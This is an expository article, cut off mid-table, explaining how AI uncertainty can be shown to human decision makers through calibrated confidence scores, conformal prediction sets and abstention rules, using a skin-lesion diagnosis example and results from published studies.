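# Conformal prediction sets and abstention as checkable displays of AI uncertainty for human decision makers

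## Three ways to show a person how unsure an AI system is

The usual way to show a person how far to rely on an AI system is to show one answer, often with a percentage beside it. Researchers have also proposed conformal prediction and abstention. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a stated rate, such as nine times in ten. Abstention is a simpler method in which the system gives no answer when it would be too likely to be wrong.

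In all of these, a model advises and a person decides. For example, a radiologist reads a scan with the software's reading at hand, or a loan officer sees an estimated chance of repayment before deciding whether to approve a loan. Leaving the decision to the person can make sense even when the model is more accurate, because the person may know things that the model has no access to. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has looked after a patient for years. The model has learned from far more records than any doctor could read, but none of them contains what this doctor has noticed about this patient. That knowledge improves decisions only if the doctor can tell which cases to use it on, which requires some sign of when the model is likely to be wrong.

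### One photograph, three displays

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) imagine a telehealth doctor who looks at a photograph of a patient's skin along with a computer vision model's predictions. Suppose the model scores five conditions for one photograph: benign mole 0.55, melanoma 0.25, seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless, waxy growth) 0.12, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) 0.06 and wart 0.02. The tool's designer can show the doctor these scores in three ways.

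| Display | What the doctor sees | What the designer might claim for it |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | "Benign mole, 55%" | Of answers shown with 55%, 55 in 100 are right |
| Prediction set | "Benign mole, melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis" | The list contains the true condition in 90 of 100 cases |
| Abstention | "No answer: too uncertain" | When the tool does answer, it is wrong in at most 5 of 100 cases |

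The cut-offs in the table are assumed. The set includes every condition scoring at least 0.10, and the abstaining tool answers only when its top score is at least 0.80. Designers set such cut-offs using past cases with known answers.

The scores are the same in each row, but the doctor learns different things from each display. The point prediction omits melanoma, which matters because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, missing a melanoma can do so much harm that a doctor should follow up on the possibility even when another diagnosis is more likely. The set includes melanoma but doesn't show that the model scores a benign mole more than twice as high. Abstention shows neither of these facts, only that the doctor should not rely on the tool for this case.

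A prediction set also differs from a top-k list, which always shows the k highest-scoring answers, however unsure the model is. A top-3 list for this photograph would contain the same three conditions as the set. If the model scored another photograph 0.98 for wart, the list would still contain three conditions, but the set would shrink to a singleton, a set with one answer.

### What a confidence score claims

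The 55% in the table is a confidence score, the number a model attaches to an answer as its estimated chance of being right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: given 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. Formally,

P(answer is right | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

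The 55% is a statement about many answers, so finding out that the mole in the photograph is a melanoma does not refute it.

Researchers usually measure how poorly calibrated a model is with the expected calibration error. They sort the model's answers into bins by confidence score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0, and an error of 0.09 means that scores and accuracy differ by about nine percentage points on average.

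The raw scores of a neural network often fail this test. The network's last layer produces one number per condition, and a function called softmax exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of all the results. The scores are therefore positive and sum to 1, as probabilities do, but this calculation does not ensure that they match how often the model is right.

Training can also push the scores too high. The standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gives to the correct label. Once the network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still lower the penalty by raising those scores, since the penalty for a score of 0.99 is about a tenth of the penalty for 0.90. On new cases the network makes more mistakes, but its scores stay high. Guo and colleagues saw this in an image classifier, whose probabilities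 got worse while its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy therefore has little reason to stop training earlier.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax step. The developer picks the temperature that makes the scores best fit a batch of held-out cases. If the skin tool needed a temperature of 2, its five scores would become roughly 0.38, 0.25, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.07. The order stays the same, so the tool's answer is still "benign mole", but with much less confidence.

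*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models are underconfident, rather than overconfident, on the kind of images they were trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. But recalibrating one model, EVA, made its calibration worse on badly corrupted images. When Hekler and colleagues degraded pictures from a standard collection of skin-lesion images, calibration error rose along with classification error. This is a problem for a tool that has to work on whatever photograph a patient sends in.

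Asking a general-purpose model how sure it is doesn't seem to help much either. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) had three models from the low and middle price tiers rate their confidence in their own diagnoses from one to five, on 78 cases that three dermatologists had also assessed. The ratings were too high given how often the models agreed with the dermatologists. They also barely tracked how hard a case was, which makes them a poor guide to which photographs need a second look. Stronger models may do better.

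### Changing the number to change the decision

The miscalibration discussed so far has been a defect, but designers can also introduce it on purpose. People do not treat a stated 70% as a statistician would, so a designer who knows how they treat it could show them a different number and perhaps help them make better decisions.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked online participants to make four kinds of yes-or-no judgment: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, and a person's income bracket. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was actually the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with a calibration error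 of 0.074.

From these data the researchers built a model of how people respond to advice. In about half of all cases people did not move at all. They then searched for the transformation of displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate, according to that model. It had the form

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)),

where A is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer. With α = 1 and β = 0 the number stays as it was. A positive β sets a floor: at β = 1 the display never drops below 73%. Treat the skin photograph as a yes-or-no question about a benign mole, set both α and β to 1, and the 55% turns into 77%.

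New participants then saw either the original or the inflated confidence. The inflated confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants on the painting and city tasks, it added 5.2 percentage points overall (8.5 for paintings, 1.7 for cities). In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, James Zou, one of the researchers, suggested that people may take advice seriously only if the adviser seems pretty sure of it.

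The result is less surprising given how much more accurate the advice was than the people receiving it. On the paintings, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time, so almost anything that moved people towards the advice would have helped. The drawback is overreliance, which means following the advice when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been right. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their altered display can mislead the user, and they do not recommend it for practical use. They also gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so participants could not find out that the confidence was inflated.

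Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, distorted probabilities for a related reason. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so the researchers altered calibrated forecasts in the opposite direction, hoping people would then perceive the correct probability. In tasks about rain and loans, calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts. The distorted numbers made people follow the forecasts more closely, while their stated trust in the model stayed the same. Following forecasts more closely does not necessarily mean making better decisions, however, and the correction is troubling in medicine because the researchers' formula would display a 25% chance of melanoma as 19%.

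Other experiments suggest the opposite. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average stated confidence differed, at 60%, 70% or 80%. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when stated confidence matched accuracy, compared with 7.2 points at 80% confidence and 6.5 at 60%. Only about a quarter of the people in the two miscalibrated groups noticed the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration. Most then recognised it, but they also came to distrust the AI's answers and did no better overall.

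This is the cleanest of these comparisons, and it conflicts with the idea that inflated confidence generally helps. The most likely explanation is that inflating confidence helps when the advice is far better than the person's own judgment, as it was for the paintings, and stops helping as that gap closes. None of these studies tested this directly.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker difference. Its 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice came from a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the puzzles. People's accuracy rose by 20 points when the labels were "calibrated", but by only 2 when they were "miscalibrated". With miscalibrated labels, people were also more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and much more likely to reject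 correct advice.

But Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They apply it to the eight puzzles on which the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" to the seven on which it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong one time in five when it reports 80% confidence. The same people also saw both kinds of label, on different puzzles and in a fixed order. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that people follow confidence labels and lose nearly all the benefit of advice when the labels mislead, but it does not compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Nor does it refute Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose formula raised the confidence shown for all advice but still showed higher confidence for surer advice.

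A skewed signal would matter less if people could learn to correct for it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly.

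Participants learned quickly. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an ordinary AI (62% to 86%) or an underconfident one (62% to 88%). They had more trouble with an AI whose confidence was reversed, so that high scores meant it was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned this pattern.

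This suggests that miscalibration can be corrected and that deliberate inflation won't work for long, since users who see outcomes will presumably learn to discount the number. Both conclusions depend on feedback. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder if feedback were delayed or absent, as it often will be for a telehealth doctor. A biopsy result takes time, and a patient whom the doctor has reassured may never have a biopsy.

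Even perfect calibration may not be enough, because the doctor has information that the model lacks. Suppose that 55% of the photographs the tool scores 0.55 for a benign mole do show one. The share might be 30% among the half that worry the doctor and 80% among the other half. The score would then be calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. Nalisnick and colleagues cite theoretical work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, which concludes that for a model to give good advice, its scores have to be calibrated among cases that the person feels equally sure about.

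### What "honest" means

If a designer can raise a confidence score because people decide better that way, the user cannot tell whether "77%" reports the model's confidence or was chosen to influence the decision. The display therefore needs to be honest, which from here on means that it states a frequency an outsider could find false. A hospital auditor, for example, could check that frequency against the tool's past outputs and the eventual diagnoses, without trusting the designer or looking inside the model.

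The definition requires a claim that could be proved wrong, whether or not it is true. The inflated 77% meets this requirement because an auditor could refute it by counting. Nobody could refute "high confidence" or a bare "benign mole" this way, because neither states a frequency.

A display that is honest in this sense may still be uninformative. Suppose 60% of the photographs sent to a clinic show benign moles. A tool that ignored the photograph and displayed "benign mole, 60%" every time would be perfectly calibrated. Likewise, a set that listed every possible condition would always include the right one. Even an informative display may not help if the person misreads it or already knew what it shows.

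Meteorologists have long separated these questions. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished whether a forecast matches what the forecaster believes, whether it matches what happens, and whether it benefits the people who use it. Everyday honesty is closest to the first. The definition used here belongs with the second, because an auditor can check forecasts against outcomes but not against beliefs.

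A numerical confidence score can also be honest by this standard, if its designer claims that it is calibrated, but that claim is harder to check. It covers every value of the score, so an auditor has to split the past cases into bins. With 1,000 cases in ten bins of 100, the measured accuracy in a bin near 80% would typically be off by about four percentage points through chance alone. To test a claim that sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, the auditor can use all 1,000 cases together, and the typical chance error is about one point.

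## How a conformal prediction set is built and what it guarantees

Conformal prediction lets a designer aim for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, even though the model's confidence scores may be badly wrong. The designer takes past cases with known answers and finds the score that the right answer reached in about 90% of them. That score becomes the cut-off, and the set for a new case includes every answer that scores at least that high.

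*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces the method to Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group in the 1990s. The original version retrains the model for every possible answer to every new case, which is impractical for a large neural network. Most designers now use split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and sets aside some cases to find the cut-off.

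### Setting the threshold

Suppose the designer of the skin tool has set aside 99 photographs with confirmed diagnoses as a calibration set and has not used them to train the model. The designer wants coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true condition, to be at least 1 − α, with α = 0.10. The designer builds the sets in four steps.

1. For each calibration photograph, compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the true condition fits the model's output badly. The simplest choice is one minus the confidence score of the true condition. If the model gave the true condition 0.70, the nonconformity score is 0.30.
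2. Sort the 99 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where n is the number of calibration cases and the brackets mean rounding up. Here (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, so the 90th smallest score is the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, compute the nonconformity score that each condition would have if it were the true one. The set contains every condition whose score is at or below the threshold.

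If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the photograph from the telehealth example comes out like this:

| Condition | Confidence score | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mole | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Melanoma | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |
| Wart | 0.02 | 0.98 | No |

The earlier three-condition set was based on an assumed cut-off of 0.10. The cut-off calculated from the calibration set is 0.20, so seborrhoeic keratosis drops out. If the model scores another photograph 0.93 for a benign mole, the other four conditions share the remaining 0.07. None of them can reach the cut-off, so the set contains only benign mole.

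With very few calibration cases, the position in step 3 can lie beyond the end of the list. With eight cases and a 90% target, for example, the position is ninth in a list of eight scores. The threshold is then infinite, and the tool has to list every condition. A 90% target therefore needs at least nine calibration cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

A set can also be empty. If the threshold were 0.40, a condition would need a confidence score of at least 0.60 to enter, and no condition in the table scores that high. Empty sets are most likely with very accurate models. If a model's top answer is right 97% of the time, showing that answer alone would exceed the 90% target, so the threshold falls until some sets are empty. A designer can avoid this by always including the top answer, which cannot lower coverage.

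### Why nine sets in ten contain the answer

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case is therefore as likely as any other to be the most unusual. Random draws from the same stream of patients meet this condition, but the model's training cases do not, because the model has been fitted to them and will usually score their true conditions too high.

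Suppose someone knew the new patient's diagnosis and computed the nonconformity score of the true condition. Together with the calibration scores, that makes 100 scores. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, because the cases are exchangeable.

The set contains the true condition if the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when at most 89 calibration scores lie below the new one, which puts it somewhere in the first 90 places out of 100. The probability of that is 90/100. In general,

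P(the set contains the true answer) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1),

which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only push coverage up.

This argument holds regardless of the model's quality. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the nonconformity scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. A hospital therefore can't infer from 90% coverage that its model is good, but it can recognize a poor model by its large sets.

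Any method that guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data is a conformal method with some nonconformity score. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof of this known result. A designer who wants this guarantee therefore mainly has to choose which score to use.

### Making the set longer when the case is harder

The simple score applies the same cut-off to every photograph. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, object that this treats easy and hard cases alike. If a tool that distinguishes ten conditions gives each one a confidence score of 0.10 because the photograph is unclear, none reaches the 0.20 cut-off, and the set is empty when it should be largest.

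Romano and colleagues started from the ideal case in which the true probabilities are known. A designer could then add conditions from the most to the least likely until their total reached 90%. A model's confidence scores are not true probabilities, so stopping at 90% may give the wrong coverage. The method therefore uses the calibration set to choose where to stop. A condition's nonconformity score is now its own confidence score plus the scores of all the conditions ranked above it.

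For the telehealth photograph, the running totals are 0.55, 0.80, 0.92, 0.98 and 1.00. If the calibration set gives a threshold of 0.91, the tool adds conditions until the total reaches it, which takes three: benign mole, melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis. At the same threshold, the set for the photograph that scored 0.93 for a mole has one condition, and the set for the unclear photograph has all ten. This method is called adaptive prediction sets (APS). Always including the condition that crosses the threshold makes coverage slightly higher than the target, so Romano and colleagues decide at random whether to include it.

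APS works less well when there are many possible labels. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With a network called ResNet-152 and 90% coverage, APS sets averaged 10.4 labels, while fixed-length lists with the same coverage averaged 2.6. APS sets are larger because the order of the hundreds of unlikely labels is mostly noise. When the true label is among them, many other labels are added to the running total before it, and a few such cases raise the threshold for every image.

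Their remedy, regularised adaptive prediction sets or RAPS, adds a penalty to labels far down the list:

nonconformity score = running total + λ × max(0, rank − k).

Here rank is the label's place in the model's ordering, k is the number of places without a penalty, and λ is the size of the penalty. With k = 2 and λ = 0.05, the five totals for the skin photograph become 0.55, 0.80, 0.97, 1.08 and 1.15. The designer applies the same penalty to the calibration cases, so the proof of coverage still holds. On ImageNet this cut the average set to 2.1 labels.

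The smallest sets are not necessarily the most useful, however. Angelopoulos and colleagues also sorted 20,000 images by difficulty, measured by the true label's rank in the model's ordering. The last three columns below each give coverage, then average set size. The RAPS column uses a milder penalty (λ = 0.01) than the one that gave the average of 2.1.

| Rank of the true label | Share of images | Simple score | APS | RAPS |
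|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 100%, 1.5 labels | 95%, 5.2 labels | 96%, 2.5 labels |
| 2 to 3 | 13% | 81%, 2.6 | 78%, 15.7 | 80%, 6.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 4% | 23%, 3.0 | 68%, 31.7 | 70%, 9.7 |
| 7 to 10 | 2% | 0%, 2.9 | 63%, 41.0 | 60%, 11.6 |
| 11 to 100 | 3% | 0%, 2.7 | 55%, 57.8 | 26%, 14.7 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.4% | 0%, 2.4 | 23%, 96.7 | 0%, 19.1 |

The simple score produces the shortest sets, averaging 1.8 labels, but they hardly grow as the images get harder, and they never contain the true label when the model ranks it seventh or lower. The APS and RAPS sets do grow with difficulty, so a long set gives the user some reason to be careful, though even these sets omit the true label for most of the very hardest images. RAPS loses this benefit when the penalty is heavy. At λ = 1, its longest sets have only five labels, and it too omits every true label ranked seventh or lower.

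A top-k list can also have 90% coverage if the designer picks k by checking past cases. But its fixed length doesn't show when the model is less certain, and it tends to be longer than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) used both top-3 lists and RAPS sets in an experiment with human participants. There were three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, emotions in online comments and types of name in sentences. The RAPS sets averaged 1.68, 2.49 and 1.82 labels respectively, and their coverage was at most about three percentage points below that of the lists.

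### Average coverage and the individual patient

The proof establishes marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all the patients who might turn up. The telehealth doctor would prefer conditional coverage, which is coverage for patients like this one. The two are easy to confuse. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient, John Smith, for whom a conformal tool shows diseases B and D at the 95% level, and they interpret this as a 95% probability that he has B or D. The guarantee does not support that reading. Hullman and colleagues found the same mistake in applied papers that call conformal sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

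The set for the skin photograph contains benign mole and melanoma, whose confidence scores add up to 0.80. If those scores are accurate, the set contains the correct diagnosis for only 80% of photographs like this one. Easier photographs, such as the one scored 0.93 for a mole, bring the average up to the guaranteed rate.

The shortfall can be concentrated in a recognisable group of people. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) describes a tool with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both men and women could be unhappy with calling the error rate 5%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for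 every patient under 25.

Coverage can also fall short for a particular diagnosis. If 5% of the photographs sent to a clinic show melanomas, a tool could leave melanoma out of the prediction set for all of them and still reach 95% coverage overall.

No method can fix this without making assumptions about the patients. Vovk proved this in 2012, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. No two photographs are identical pixel for pixel, so the calibration set contains no copy of a given new photograph. A second population of patients could be the same as the real one, except that anyone who sends in this exact photograph has a wart. Calibration sets drawn from the two populations would look the same, so the method would treat the photograph the same way in both. To keep a 90% guarantee for this photograph in the second population, the method must include "wart" in the prediction set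 at least 90% of the time, so it must do the same in the real population.

The same reasoning applies to every other condition, so with five conditions the set for this photograph must contain at least 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 of them on average. Tibshirani and colleagues compare such a method with one that ignores the photograph and lists every condition 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%. The first method's sets are no smaller on average than the second's.

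The second population is unrealistic, because photographs that look almost the same usually show the same condition. But a method that relies on this has to assume it, and its guarantee is then only as reliable as the assumption. Textbook linear regression, for example, provides prediction intervals with conditional coverage because it assumes that outcomes vary around a straight line in a particular way. Conditional coverage is also possible for a tool that uses only a few coarse facts, such as sex and age band, because the calibration set can then contain many patients exactly like the new one. More data also makes the problem smaller, and *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that conditional coverage is achievable in a strong sense in the limit of unlimited data.

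Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. One crude way to achieve this is to build sets with 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 1% of patients, fell in one such group, they would be at most 10% of that group. But 99% sets are much longer than 90% sets, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. This is because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients, such as exactly those for whom the tool does badly.

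### Separate thresholds for groups chosen in advance

The designer can manage this problem by naming the groups beforehand, splitting the calibration set by group, and finding a threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so men and women, for example, each get at least 90% coverage, though they may not benefit equally from it.

The same approach works for diagnoses, even though the tool doesn't know the true one. The designer finds one threshold from past melanomas, another from past warts, and so on. For a new photograph, the tool compares each diagnosis's nonconformity score with the threshold for that diagnosis. Among patients who have melanoma, at least 90% of the sets will include it. For a skin tool, this probably matters more than 90% coverage overall, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing a wart.

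This takes a lot of data. If melanomas make up 5% of photographs, the designer needs about 1,980 photographs to collect 99 melanomas. Five age bands and six skin types make 30 groups, which need 2,970 photographs if all the groups are equally common. If the rarest group accounts for 0.5% of patients, collecting 99 of its members takes nearly 20,000 photographs. The guarantee holds for any number of cases, so the designer could use fewer per group, but the thresholds would then depend heavily on which cases were in the calibration set.

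### The luck of the calibration set

The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients, so even a single overall threshold depends on luck. A hospital draws one calibration set and may use the resulting threshold for years. If the 99 photographs happened to be easy ones, the 90th smallest nonconformity score will be too low, and the prediction sets will be too small as long as the hospital uses that threshold.

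Vovk's work shows how much this matters. With no ties, the long-run coverage that a hospital gets from its one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With n = 99 and α = 0.10 this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. If many hospitals each drew their own 99 photographs, about two-thirds would end up with coverage between 87% and 93%. About 6% of them would have coverage below 85%. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases, so halving it takes four times as many. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

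Advocates of conformal prediction often point out that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which is attractive in medicine, where labelled cases are scarce. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, December 2025) argues that the guarantee applies to a clinic that draws a new calibration set before each round of use, and that medical users risk overlooking this. Real clinics calibrate once, or rarely.

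Coverage can meet its target on average while some small calibration sets give coverage well below it. Researchers showed this on microscope images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine types. They trained the model on 10,000 images, drew many small calibration sets from the rest and measured the coverage each one produced. The target was 90%. With calibration sets of only ten images, average coverage met the target, as the theory requires, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

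The 19% almost exactly matches Vovk's result. With ten cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores lie in the lowest 85% of the distribution. This happens with probability 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. The experiment therefore doesn't show a flaw in the mathematics, but the warning about how people use it is sound. A hospital that reads "valid for any sample size" and calibrates on ten patients has roughly a one-in-five chance of getting a tool with coverage below 85%, well short of the stated level.

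Kladny and colleagues add that guarantees for a single calibration set are informative only when that calibration set is very large. That seems too pessimistic if the hospital can accept somewhat longer prediction sets. Suppose it has 99 calibration cases and uses the 95th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 90th. By Vovk's formula, it can then be about 97% sure that its long-run coverage is at least 90%, but its prediction sets will be longer because they will have about 95% coverage on average. With only ten cases, which may be all there are for a rare disease, even using the largest score as the threshold gives only a 65% chance of reaching 90% coverage.

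### When new patients differ from past ones

More calibration cases don't help if the new patients are unlike the ones used for calibration. Suppose the designer calibrated the skin tool on sharp photographs taken in a clinic, and patients now send in blurred ones from their phones. The cases are no longer exchangeable, so the new nonconformity score is no longer equally likely to take any place among the 100. If blur lowers the confidence scores of the true conditions, more of them will miss the cut-off, and coverage will drop below 90%. The theorem doesn't limit how far coverage can drop, and the display would still show 90%.

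The most reliable repair is to collect a new calibration set from the new patients. The model can stay as it is, because the proof does not require its training data to resemble the new patients' data. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this repair with ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder collection of images in the same categories as ImageNet. ResNet-152's top answer was right 78% of the time on the original images and 67% on the new ones. After the researchers reset the threshold using 5,000 of the new images, RAPS coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.1 labels to 5.7, reflecting the model's poorer performance on these images.

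New labelled cases are often slow or expensive to get. If only the mix of patients has changed, the designer can reweight the old cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a tool that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its calibration set is half infants and half adults, but the hospital's patients are 5% infants and 95% adults. Each infant in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and each adult a weight of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and the designer takes the threshold from the weighted scores. This restores the full guarantee if the designer knows how the mix has changed and a given scan still indicates the same diseases with the same probabilities. The second condition would fail if a new disease appeared.

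Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With these weights, 100 calibration cases are equivalent to only about 55 unweighted ones, so coverage will vary more from one calibration set to the next.

If patients change gradually, the designer can give recent cases more weight than old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates quote a bound on the loss of coverage that depends on the total variation distance between each past case's distribution and the new patient's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most 0.02 for every calibration case, coverage is at least 0.90 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.86. The designer never knows these distances exactly, so the bound is more useful for justifying the extra weight on recent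 cases than for telling a doctor what coverage to expect.

Online methods, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjust the threshold as outcomes come in, without modeling how the patients change. In a simple version with a 90% target, the tool raises its threshold by nine small steps whenever a set misses the true answer and lowers it by one step whenever a set contains it. The threshold stays level only if nine sets contain the answer for every one that misses it, so the long-run share of sets that contain the answer settles near 90% however the patients change.

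This guarantee is weaker than the original one because it covers only the share of sets that contain the true answer over a long run of patients. A good month can make up for a bad one, and a tool could in principle meet the guarantee by alternating between sets that are far too long and sets that are far too short. The method also requires learning the true answer soon after each prediction, which a weather service can do but the telehealth doctor often cannot.

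## How an abstention rule is built and what it guarantees

The designer of an abstaining tool also has to set a threshold for how sure the model must be before the doctor sees its answer. The telehealth example assumed a threshold of 0.80 for the top score. A designer can justify a threshold by the consequences of errors and abstentions, or by the maximum error rate allowed.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the cost-based answer in 1970, in research that grew out of character recognition. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs d, which covers the doctor's extra time. If the model's top answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average. This is no more than the cost of abstaining if 1 − p ≤ d, so the tool should

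answer if p ≥ 1 − d, and otherwise abstain.

A cut-off of 0.80 therefore suits a designer who thinks an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error. If an error counts as a loss of 1, an abstention counts as a loss of 0.20. For the skin photograph, answering "benign mole" would have an average loss of 0.45, so the tool abstains. For the photograph that the model scores 0.93 for a mole, answering has an average loss of only 0.07, so the tool answers. If an abstention counted as a loss of 0.50, perhaps because no doctor was free for hours, the tool should answer in both cases.

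The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as each estimate falls on the correct side of the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with d = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because either is enough to answer. But if photographs scored 0.80 are right only 70% of the time, answering has an expected loss of 0.30 per photograph, compared with 0.20 for abstaining, so the tool should have abstained. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as a neural network's raw scores often do. It proposed a separate cut-off for each class.

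Some errors do more harm than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is higher than the loss assigned to abstaining. Suppose missing a melanoma has a loss of 10 and every other error still has a loss of 1. If the photograph scored 0.93 for a mole has a melanoma score of 0.03, the expected loss from answering "benign mole" is 0.03 × 10 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.34. The tool should then abstain on this photograph, which it would have answered if all errors had the same loss.

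The harms from a wrong answer and from an unnecessary abstention are hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages and hands control to the driver. It is not obvious how much worse a mistake by the autopilot is than a needless handover, but a designer may still be able to name an acceptable error rate.

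### The trade-off between errors and answers

Two numbers describe an abstaining tool. The answer rate is the share of cases in which it gives an answer, and the selective risk is its error rate on those cases. With a cut-off t,

answer rate = P(top score ≥ t),

selective risk = P(answer is wrong | top score ≥ t).

If the skin tool answers 400 of 1,000 photographs and gets 8 of those wrong, its answer rate is 40% and its selective risk is 2%. Much of the technical literature calls the answer rate "coverage", but for prediction sets that word means how often the set contains the true answer.

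Raising the cut-off usually lowers both numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this trade-off for the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They chose a cut-off for each of six error limits and tested each cut-off on about 25,000 other images. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Error limit | Answer rate | Selective risk | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96.1% | 24.5% | 236 |
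| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% | 170 |
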